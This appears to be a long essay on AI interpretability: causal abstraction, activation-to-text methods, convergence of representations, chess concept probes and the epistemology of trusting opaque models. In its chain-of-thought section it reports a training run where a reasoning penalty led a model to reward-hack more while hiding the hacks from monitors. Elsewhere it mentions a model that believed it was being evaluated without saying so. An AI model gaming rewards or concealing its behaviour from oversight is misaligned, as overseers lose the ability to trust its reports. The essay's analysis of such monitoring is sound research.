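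Philosophers met this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a brain to carry out an algorithm. The early answer was that the brain's states must map onto the algorithm's, but a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many people that this condition was far too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues see causal abstraction as a stricter replacement, though they acknowledge that it still allows one circuit to be described as another. In their second circuit, one inner part, D₁, records whether the first two inputs match, and the other, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four. No part of this circuit checks whether the last two inputs match, but they match exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree, so anyone can redescribe the second circuit as the first without error.

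To hold B₂ at 1 in the redescribed circuit, someone has to make D₂ copy D₁, which rewires a part instead of fixing its value. The circuit checks the second pair of inputs if and only if this rewiring counts as an ordinary intervention. Geiger and colleagues also define a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each part of the system can belong to only one variable in the simple model. The redescription breaks that rule because it uses D₁ for both B₁ and B₂.

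Most studies limit the translation in another way, by allowing only linear ones, which take weighted sums of activations. This blocks many of the tricks, but it also assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be.

Geiger and colleagues think these questions are best pursued in connection with generalisation and prediction, and this seems the most promising approach. If a researcher fits a translation on single digits and it also predicts the results of swaps with three-digit numbers, she has probably found something in the network. A translation that merely matched up the states it was fitted on would give no predictions for new ones. This test doesn't draw a sharp line between good and bad translations, but it can show her that a translation has failed.

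*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) suggests a further check. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard software found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content. The software had tested many points without correcting for their number, so some passed by chance. If 100,000 points are tested at a threshold of one in a thousand, about 100 will pass even when there is no real effect. Méloux and colleagues report similar results throughout interpretability, where even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

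They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against explicit alternatives. For the addition network, the alternatives would include the other two pairings and an untrained network of the same design. If a translation scores as well on the untrained network, its score reflects the translation itself rather than what the trained network learned.

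### Several accounts of one network

Even without any tricks, more than one causal model can fit. For example, an addition network could have three hidden units that copy a, b and c, and an output unit that adds all three at once. We can treat the first two hidden units as a group that stands for S and swap them together. The swap from (4, 5, 6) replaces 1 and 2 with 4 and 5, and the output is 12, as predicted. Every other swap succeeds too, and so does every swap if we instead group the second and third units to stand for b + c. Both causal models score 100% under the strict rule about parts, even though this network never adds two numbers before it adds the third.

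The two models don't conflict as claims about interventions, since each is right about what happens when someone swaps its group of units. But a reader would be wrong to take "first forms S" as a description of an event inside the network, because a perfect score doesn't show that such an event happens.

In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and different co-authors studied small networks that compute logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and an algorithm could match it in more than one place. They leave open whether this matters. If an explanation only has to support prediction and control, having several is not a serious problem.

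When several circuits can each explain the same behavior in a network, whether that is a problem seems to depend on what the explanation is for. An engineer who finds a circuit that explains a network's reliance on a hospital watermark may remove it and discover that another circuit does the same thing. An eye doctor looking for a hypothesis about optic discs can use any explanation that leads her to measure the right thing.

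Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that the ur-explanation is unique, and their definition does rule out some rivals. For example, the copying network's layer contains 4 and 5 rather than 9, so the account with S doesn't match its activations. But the definition excludes that account by requiring more detail, which makes explanations harder to read. A shorter account leaves more room for others that fit equally well.

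### Turning activations into sentences

The researchers with the best access to large models have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break its models into understandable components and describe how those components interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a full account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems where it can measure its progress by December 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

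*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises more encouraging recent work by the company Goodfire, which argues that single units in language models are easier to interpret than people assumed. In one type of model, removing the weakest 92% of unit activations increased the model's error measure by only 2.9%. Most units seemed to become active in one kind of context, unlike the image unit that responded to cat heads, car bodies and bees, and automatically written descriptions could predict when they would. However, a list of what each unit responds to does not yet explain how the units produce an answer together, and nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the finding holds for those laboratories' unpublished designs.

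What Lindsey finds more tractable is translating a model's internal activity into text. One method comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation, h, into a written description, t. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, giving ĥ:

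h → t → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation ĥ close to the original h. The idea is that a description that is enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of its information. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions are uninformative and the rebuilt activations inaccurate at first, but both improve with training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same improvement in three Claude models. The descriptions included facts about a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could have inferred from the conversation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. In a test where software agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the method did better than those without it, and could succeed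 even without access to that model's training data.

These results are useful, but the training goal is odd for an explanation. The distortion, in the sense of Shannon's rate-distortion function, is the distance between two lists of numbers, the original activation and the rebuilt one, and no one chose that measure with a reader's question in mind. A description could get a conversation's topic right but invent a detail about the user, and the penalty would be small if the detail hardly affected the rebuilt activation. The two models could also develop a private code in which "a rainy afternoon" meant that the user was a doctor, and they would score just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. Starting from copies of a model that already writes English probably helps, and they check their case studies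 with other methods, including changing the prompt.

The descriptions are also better suited to the first of Harding's tests than to the second. They can show that an activation contains information about a user's occupation, but someone has to intervene to find out whether the model uses that information.

A second method, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number at one stage would change each number at a later stage, and the lens averages such tables over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy values, which corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, discards most of the clusters that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. It finds the intermediate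 steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the result like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. The readout looks direct, but it depends heavily on someone's judgement about which readings are poor and which words are spurious.

Lindsey says that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. One reason to use them is that an easier source of text is getting worse.

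### Reasoning that a model writes down

That easier source is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify explanations drawn from it as system-level and outside mechanistic interpretability, but reading it is by far the easiest way to learn what a model is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

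Training can widen the gap. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

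If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459, while the number it did mention fell only from 888 to about 801. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though the model was hacking more.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact numbers may not carry over. In a similar Google run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after the reasoning was hidden from the training process. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, and Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

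The text stayed readable throughout, but it drifted away from the process it was supposed to describe because training rewarded the drift. Something similar could presumably happen to translated activations if a developer trained a model to produce innocent-looking ones. The drift is also a problem for bounded factivity, which asks users to state an explanation's limits, because the limits changed during training. Someone who checked the reasoning early in the run could have correctly reported that it left out about one hack in nine, but by the end it left out more than one in three.

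## Whether human and machine concepts can be compared at all

Fazi raises a more basic concern than the drift in a model's written reasoning, which at least happened in ordinary words. If a network's abstractions have no counterpart in human thought, nobody could put them into words, however good the tools for inspecting the network.

Arguments about whether human and machine concepts can be compared often confuse three claims: that machine concepts differ from human ones, that they are hard to translate into terms people could grasp, and that translating them is impossible. There is plenty of evidence that the concepts differ, but writers often present it as evidence that they can't be translated.

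### Handwritten zeros

Fazi's example is a program that learns to recognise a handwritten zero. A person might think of the digit as a vertical oval, but nobody tells the program that. It gets thousands of scans of zeros, each one a grid of numbers for lighter and darker pixels, and it picks up complex patterns in those numbers. Fazi says that a human would not have abstracted these patterns and could not have done so. From there, her argument runs as follows:

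1. A network forms its own abstractions, as the program does with zeros.
2. To share an abstraction, the one who communicates it and the one who receives it need some common experience.
3. People and computing machines have no common ground of experience.
4. So there is no common standard for measuring their abstractions against each other. They are incommensurable.

On this view, explaining a network is a problem of communication, and better engineering may not solve it. Fazi discusses a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that tried to make AI systems understandable by translating between machine and human. She suspects that people who open the black box this way may find that there was never anything to translate. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself, strengthens her case because people contributed little even to its training data.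 She thinks "non-human" describes the program better than "superhuman".

The example of the zeros supports a weaker conclusion than the one Fazi draws. People supplied the labels, so the program sorts scans into a category that people invented, and only how it does so is unfamiliar. Even if nobody would have thought of a pattern, people might still be able to grasp it once someone pointed it out.

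The premise about common experience also looks too strong. Nobody has experienced the spin of an electron, yet physicists teach the idea with equations and experiments. A teacher and a student seem to need only a shared set of examples and some way to check the student's answers. A person and a program have at least that much in common, since both can sort the same scans. That may not be enough, but experiments can help to show how much people can learn from such examples.

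### What Kuhn and Feyerabend meant

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. People can still compare the two lengths, and the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side.

In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend independently applied the word "incommensurable" to successive scientific theories. Feyerabend saw the problem as one of meaning. Kuhn also thought that scientists on either side of a revolution may differ in their methods, in what they perceive and in how they classify things. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and the oxygen theory that replaced theirs has no term for it. Critics accused both philosophers of making science irrational, because it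 is hard to see how anyone could have good reasons to change theories without a shared measure. As Fazi reports, both rejected the charge. They held that scientists can compare incommensurable theories, but doing so is much harder than earlier philosophers had assumed.

Kuhn also distinguished translating a term from interpreting it. "Phlogiston" has no equivalent in modern chemistry, so nobody can translate it word for word. But a historian can explain how chemists used it, and a student can learn to use it the same way. Likewise, people could learn a machine's concept even if it has no human equivalent.

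Fazi uses this distinction against DARPA, whose programme treated interpreting a machine as a kind of translation. The distinction also weakens her own conclusion, because interpretation might work even where there is nothing to translate. She says she wants a more radical notion of incommensurability than Kuhn's or Feyerabend's. But she accepts that people can't avoid comparing themselves with machines, and that the comparison will always be partial. The radical notion depends heavily on the premise about common experience.

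### Davidson's argument about languages

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that the idea of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking made no sense. In a 1974 essay, he treated a conceptual scheme as a language, or as a set of languages that people can translate into one another. Two schemes would then differ completely only if nobody could translate anything from one into the other. But to recognise a creature's sounds as an untranslatable language, an observer would need a test for language that didn't depend on translation, and Davidson didn't think there was one.

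He also considered partial failures. A visitor who calls whales "fish" may have a different concept of fish, or she may have the usual concept and a false belief about whales. A listener can tell which only by talking to her about other animals and finding that they mostly agree. Local differences in concepts therefore make sense only against a background of shared beliefs.

Shane Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses this argument against Fazi's later work. In a 2024 article, Fazi proposed that a large language model produces real language by building a unified "world within", which does not refer to the world outside. Denson agrees that the language is real but thinks that the separate world is the kind of conceptual scheme Davidson argued was impossible. People understand most of what a chatbot writes, and they can recognize its false statements only because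 they take most of the rest to be about the world they live in. Denson concludes that the model's sentences refer, on the whole, to that world, through the many people who wrote its training text.

This is convincing for sentences, but most of the systems in this debate don't produce any. A network that predicts sex from a retinal photograph outputs a number. Davidson's method begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true, and the network doesn't hold sentences true in any ordinary sense. Someone could stretch the method by treating a high score as agreement with the sentence "this is a woman's eye". That would interpret the network's output, which we already understand, but not the features inside it.

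Denson sees the same limit in language models. Internally, they work with long lists of numbers, and Denson says there is no translation between these and language. But Denson doesn't consider this a failure of translation either, because there is no more reason to expect the lists to be a language than the electrochemical activity in a brain. So Davidson's argument can't show that people will be able to understand a network's features. It does count against describing those features as a rival conceptual scheme, since that description treats the network as a kind of speaker.

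Even for speakers, Davidson's argument may prove less than he wanted. It gives good reason to think that nobody could recognise a wholly untranslatable language, but such a language might still exist.

### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have the more modest worry that a machine may depend on alien concepts, which people can't understand even with effort and good explanations. In the picture of overlapping circles, these concepts take up only part of the machine-only region. They matter more when more of the machine's behaviour relies on them.

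Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network. This is the weak form of what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour, as long as the system belongs to a certain class. They leave defining that class to others, but they give some reasons for taking the principle seriously.

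One argument is an analogy with computers. A universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps people can similarly understand any explanation. People have little memory and work slowly, but they can get help from notebooks, software and other people. But simulating a process is much easier than understanding it, as shown by the doctor who reworked a network's whole calculation by hand and learned nothing about eyes.

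Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to recognise this, because they also want the explanation to be short, and suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the network. If its length in characters were the square root of that number, for instance, a network with 22 million parameters would need about 4,700 characters, or a couple of pages, and one with a trillion would need a million characters, or a long book. People could read either, but nobody has shown that such explanations exist.

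Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. Physics makes very accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. They say the same of networks that predict new cases very well. Like their argument from generalisation, this supports the claim that a network has captured something real, but not the claim that what it captured has a short description.

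Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two ways the worry could be unfounded. All sufficiently capable systems might end up with the same concepts, in which case the gap between human and machine concepts would shrink as machines improve. Or the gap might remain, but people might be able to learn the machines' concepts. Researchers have tried to measure whether human and machine concepts are converging.

### How to compare two representations

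The numbers inside two networks can't be compared directly. One network may use 768 numbers for each item and another 3,200, and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other. Researchers instead give both networks the same items and compare how each arranges them.

A common measure looks at nearest neighbours. For each item i, let N_A(i) be the k items that network A places closest to it, and N_B(i) the k items that network B places closest. The score is the average, over all items, of

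(number of items in both N_A(i) and N_B(i)) / k

A score of 1 means that the networks agree on every neighbour, and 0 that they agree on none.

Suppose an image model sees six photographs and a text model reads their captions. To keep the example small, let each model place every item on a line, using a single number:

| Item | Image model | Text model | Nearest in the image model | Nearest in the text model |
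|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | Dog | Dog |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | Cat | Horse |
| Horse | 3 | 3 | Dog | Dog |
| Car | 20 | 50 | Van | Van |
| Van | 21 | 52 | Car | Bus |
| Bus | 23 | 53 | Van | Van |

With k = 1, the two models give the same nearest neighbour for four of the six items, so the score is 0.67. With k = 2, every animal's neighbours in both models are the other two animals, and every vehicle's are the other two vehicles, so the score is 1. Both models separate the animals from the vehicles, but they differ on whether a dog is more like a cat or a horse.

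Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement, including the distances. It gives 0.99 because the large gap between animals and vehicles outweighs everything else. Three reasonable calculations on the same six items therefore give 0.67, 0.99 and 1.

None of these scores measures how hard it would be to translate between the models. A low score is evidence that the models differ, but translating between them might still be easy. In the example, the models disagree about neighbours, yet anyone could convert the image model's positions into the text model's by reading across the table.

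These measures also pose some difficulty for Fazi's argument. They compare systems that have nothing else in common by using the items themselves as a shared standard. Psychologists can add people to the comparison by asking them which items seem most alike. Fazi could reply, perhaps rightly, that this compares arrangements of items and leaves out how anyone experiences them. But a doctor who wants to know what a network detects in a photograph doesn't need to share its experience.

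### Do models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people see are shadows of a deeper reality. Their main evidence was that more capable language models agreed better with image models, as measured by the nearest-neighbour score (k = 10) on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia.

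Research in 2025 began to identify where this holds. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of the studies: Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that agreement depends on how much information the two kinds of data share, and Hadgi and colleagues found weaker agreement for models trained only on three-dimensional shapes. Other 2025 studies found that networks can behave alike while their internal representations differ.

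A more serious problem was that the scores can rise for reasons unrelated to convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two. CKA gives higher scores to networks that use more numbers per item, even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances to match by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures went with the wrong captions, and recorded the scores that came out. If τ is a score that shuffled pairs rarely exceed, the corrected score is

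(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

For example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20 if τ is 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

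Koepke and colleagues doubted even that, since two models choosing from only 1,024 pictures may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. They kept the same test pictures but let the models choose neighbours from up to 15 million items. The score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which means the models had shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours and now shared 0.08. Scores stayed stable for pairs of models that both worked with images or both with text. An image model and a language model can make sensible choices that don't match. Given a photograph of a car, the image model may pick another car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

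The larger collection makes the test stricter because the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of nearest items in proportion to the collection, agreement held steady. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They compare the models to animals whose perceptual worlds overlap, such as a tick that senses warmth and a bat that hears echoes.

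*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relations between items from the distances between them, and finds that models converge on the relations. One of its measures joins all the items by the shortest possible set of links and counts the links that two models share. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that this mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour test, because the shortest set always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. On the image and text models they examined, such links made up about 88% of the shared ones. (In the example with animals and vehicles, they make up four of the five.)

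Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree largely because some use stricter tests than others. Two models can pass a lenient test and fail a strict one. They also question the correction that removed the trend in CKA, because the way it handles the best-matching layer can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected score still rose with the size of the language model. They consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

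There is good evidence that image and text models agree on broad categories, but much less that they are converging on one detailed representation of the world. This evidence bears on whether their representations differ, but bears little on whether one can be translated into another. Koepke and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple learned formula converted an image model's representations into a form a language model could use, though they think such results come from restricted settings.

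*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that models represent the same reality, because some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. Two models could also agree with each other while both differ from people. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis predicts that if human brains share the same representation, then larger models, models trained on more tasks and models that handle several kinds of data should all match recordings of brain activity better. Even a close match wouldn't by itself let people read a network's representations, since they can't read their own brain activity either.

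### How people and language models form categories

Chen Shani, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues compared language models with people more directly in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). They took categories from classic psychology experiments in which people had sorted everyday things and rated how typical each was of its kind. A robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. They asked how models and people each trade compression against meaning, in the sense of Shannon's rate-distortion function. Putting the robin and the penguin under "bird" takes less information than describing each one separately, but loses some of what distinguishes them.

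The models' groupings matched the broad human categories fairly well but missed many finer distinctions, such as how typical each member is. By the study's measure, the models compressed information more efficiently than people, who seem to keep extra detail that helps them in different situations. This result depends on how the study scores lost meaning, just as the choice between the additive summary and the rule depended on the question a patient asked. People use categories to decide what to eat and what to run from, and scoring lost meaning by its effect on those decisions might make the human categories look more efficient.

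*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with an author in common, cites this work as showing that models' representations follow "alien optimization paths". Nothing in the earlier work is alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. It places people and models on one scale and finds them at different points, which is evidence that they differ and, if anything, evidence against incommensurability.

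### Human chess concepts inside a network

Lomasov and colleagues looked for human concepts inside a network that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They chose six concepts that players use, including control of the centre and the knight outpost (a knight protected by pawns deep in the opponent's half). The network turns each position into 1,024 numbers at each of its 18 layers. At layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, they looked for a direction in those numbers that separates positions with a concept from positions without it. Guessing would be right about half the time.

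They wanted to know whether the network had grasped the ideas or memorised familiar positions, so they also used Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting places of the back-row pieces and makes memorised openings useless. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The most successful of the three detection methods, which the team fitted on standard chess, gave these accuracies:

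| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that accuracy dropped by 10–20% across all methods, but its table shows drops of 1 to 12 percentage points, averaging 7.6. Accuracy stayed above 70% for every concept with this method. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of real understanding, but the numbers fit a milder interpretation, in which much but not all of what the detector found in standard chess carries over to unfamiliar positions.

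When the team fitted the same detector on Chess960 alone, its accuracy on Chess960 fell further for three of the six concepts and rose slightly for the other three. They suggest that these positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation is that 40 examples per concept are very few for finding a direction in a space with 1,024 dimensions.

In layers 2 and 5, the best method found well-defined concepts with about 80–85% accuracy, but by layer 15 accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%, which is close to guessing. Lomasov and colleagues say that the early layers represent chess as people do and that the later ones, which drive the strong play, become alien.

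Other explanations are less dramatic. A knight outpost is a fact about where the pieces stand, and the early layers are close to the raw description of the board, so a detector might find the outpost there simply because the board is still easy to read. In Harding's terms, this would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The team reports no test on an untrained network, which would help to show whether the network uses the information. The later layers have to produce a move, so they may discard facts about the board that no longer matter, or store them in a form that this kind of detector misses.

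The study also can't show that playing better makes a network less human, because it examined the layers of a single network, and all of them contribute to its play. To test that, researchers would have to compare stronger and weaker networks.

The fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the later layers don't organise chess around these six ideas, at least in a simple way. That makes the layers different from human thinking and perhaps harder to translate. But the detectors only test for concepts that people already have, so a score near 50% doesn't show that translation is impossible. A chess player might still be able to learn whatever the later layers contain instead.

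## Accepting results without understanding them

People can benefit from a chess network's moves without learning what its later layers contain. A club player who copied its moves would win more games, and the network's results against strong opponents give her good reason to expect this. If a good record is enough to justify belief, many people who ask for explanations of AI do not need them.

### Reasons inside and outside the algorithm

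Internalists in philosophy hold that whatever justifies a belief, such as evidence or an argument, must be available to the believer, so that she can cite the evidence or follow the argument. Externalists hold that the justification can depend on facts she knows nothing about. Under Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her, even if she has no idea how eyes work.

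Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, draws a similar line, but around the algorithm instead of the believer's mind. Under what he calls transparency, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown her how the algorithm reached it and she has reason to accept that account. He counts post-hoc methods such as LIME as transparency. Under his alternative, computational reliabilism, she is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. By this he means a tendency that extends beyond past successes to suitable cases that haven't come up yet.

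Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán looks for signs of it, which he calls reliability indicators. There are three types:

- Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates, checks against independent data and the past success of the methods used. Poor testing was a bad sign in the case of Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients overdoses.
- Computer-based scientific practice concerns how well the builders have used established theories, concepts and expert knowledge.
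- The social construction of reliability is the process in which scientists and others come to accept or reject an algorithm, through debate, experiments and attempts to replicate its results.

Durán compares this with how people come to trust a microscope. Its makers relied on the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can reject what someone reports seeing.

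Durán's main example shows why he wants more than a high score. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had not simply memorised its photographs. Durán still thinks the network's output would not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about crime.

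This verdict is hard to reconcile with Durán's definition. Under that definition, people would be justified in believing the network's outputs if they were true most of the time, whatever its builders knew about crime. He could reply that the missing science suggests the score won't be accurate elsewhere. That keeps his theory consistent, but the quality of the science then matters only as evidence about future accuracy.

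"Most of the time" also has to refer to some range of cases, and the philosopher Stefan Buijsman asks how wide that range should be for machine learning. Suppose Wu and Zhang's network is right about 95% of the people in each group. About 730 of their photographs showed people who were wanted for crimes or convicted of them, so in that collection roughly 93% of the people it labelled criminal would be labelled correctly. In a town where one person in a hundred was wanted or convicted, the figure would be about 16%. Whether most of the network's accusations are true therefore depends on where it is used. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology. It had some success in American hospitals, but only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses.

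A user who has to act therefore needs some idea of whether her case falls within the range. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that computational reliabilism can guide action only when combined with an internal type of justification, which depends on the reasons available to the particular person. They add that institutions typically have to divide up the work. This seems right for a radiologist using REDMOD, who can't run her own trial of it. She needs reasons to trust the people who did and to think her patients resemble theirs, but those reasons don't have to include an account of how the system reads a scan.

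### Koskinen and Peters on trust

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks that science needs more than this. Researchers constantly build on results they haven't checked, so they have to trust one another, and she thinks this trust is rational only if someone can take responsibility for each result. A scientist who sorts a large set of data into classes, for example, must be able to explain on request what the classes are based on and why she put a given item in one of them. Those choices can involve value judgments, such as how serious a symptom must be to count as an illness. Software can't take responsibility for them, and neither can a scientist who used an opaque network, because she doesn't know how it sorted the data.

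Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, accepts that science depends on trust but thinks no human scientist could meet Koskinen's standard for it. People don't have access to all the processes behind their own judgements, and irrelevant features can influence them unconsciously, so if opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust a scientist either. He also thinks trust comes in degrees, so some uncertainty about how a network sorts its data should lower trust without eliminating it.

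Peters denies that a good record is enough, so his view differs from Durán's definition. He wants experts to have validated the model, developers to have worked with scientists on its design, and someone to monitor it. Its explanations should be understandable, plausible, consistent, and faithful enough for the study in question. He argues that post-hoc methods can then supply the public reasons Koskinen asks for, as long as developers test them. Developers can hide the features an explanation highlights and check whether the model performs worse, or change one feature and see whether the output changes.

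Those two tests are good because they intervene on the model. Peters also suggests comparing several explanation methods and gaining confidence when they agree, but agreement is weaker evidence. Given the same baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would agree perfectly about the patient with the blood measurement, but their shared score wouldn't show whether a slightly higher measurement would raise her predicted risk.

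Koskinen's demand is also more modest than Peters makes it sound. She could ask a scientist only for criteria that a colleague can apply to the same data, without requiring a description of what went on in the scientist's brain. If the colleague gets the same classes, the criteria are adequate, even if the scientist relied partly on instinct. A network that sorts photographs well doesn't come with such criteria, and a heat map doesn't provide them.

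### What an expert's reasons are good for

Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. Asked to justify the diagnosis, she points to amyloid plaques in a particular region, describes her training on thousands of scans, and says her earlier diagnoses were highly accurate. Only the plaques explain this diagnosis, while the other two points describe her record. Peters thinks an opaque model with a good explanation tool could offer much the same combination of explanation and record.

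Experts can give wrong accounts of their own thinking. In a series of chess experiments reported in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) gave strong players a position and asked for the quickest win. It had a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Players found the five-move mate, then said they were looking for a faster one, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the mate they had already found. When the researchers changed the position so that the five-move mate no longer worked, strong players could find the shorter one.

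A companion paper, *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), found that the familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. That is a gap of roughly 600 rating points, at which the weaker player can expect about 3 points from 100 games. The effect was smaller in stronger players.

The players sincerely believed their account of how they had searched, but it was false. Their five-move mate was still correct, and anyone could have confirmed it by playing out the moves. A spectator had two good reasons to believe it, the players' ratings and the moves themselves, and the players' account of their thinking strengthened neither.

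The same is true of the neuroradiologist. Pointing at the plaques helps because a colleague can look at them too, and because medicine already connects plaques with Alzheimer's disease. It would help even if she had reached her diagnosis from some other part of the scan. Hatherley and colleagues' point about justifications that aren't the real reason is sound in such cases, because the stated reason is evidence about the patient whether or not it influenced the diagnosis.

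A heat map can work in this way only if it points to something people already know how to assess. If it marks a shadow in the lung, a radiologist can judge the shadow. If it marks the optic disc as a sign of a patient's sex, an eye doctor who looks at the disc has no more reason to believe the prediction than before. The doctor's reason to believe it is still the network's record. So the comparison with human experts, on which Oh's first full version relied heavily, is a good reason to trust records. It supports post-hoc explanations only where someone can check the reason without the machine, which is often impossible for the networks people most want explained, because they detect what nobody else can.

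### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics has a much more certain way to accept a result without understanding it than empirical science, where a good track record always leaves some doubt about the next case. If someone writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a small program called a kernel can check that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A reader who trusts the kernel, and knows that the formal statement is the one she cares about, can be as sure of the theorem as of almost anything.

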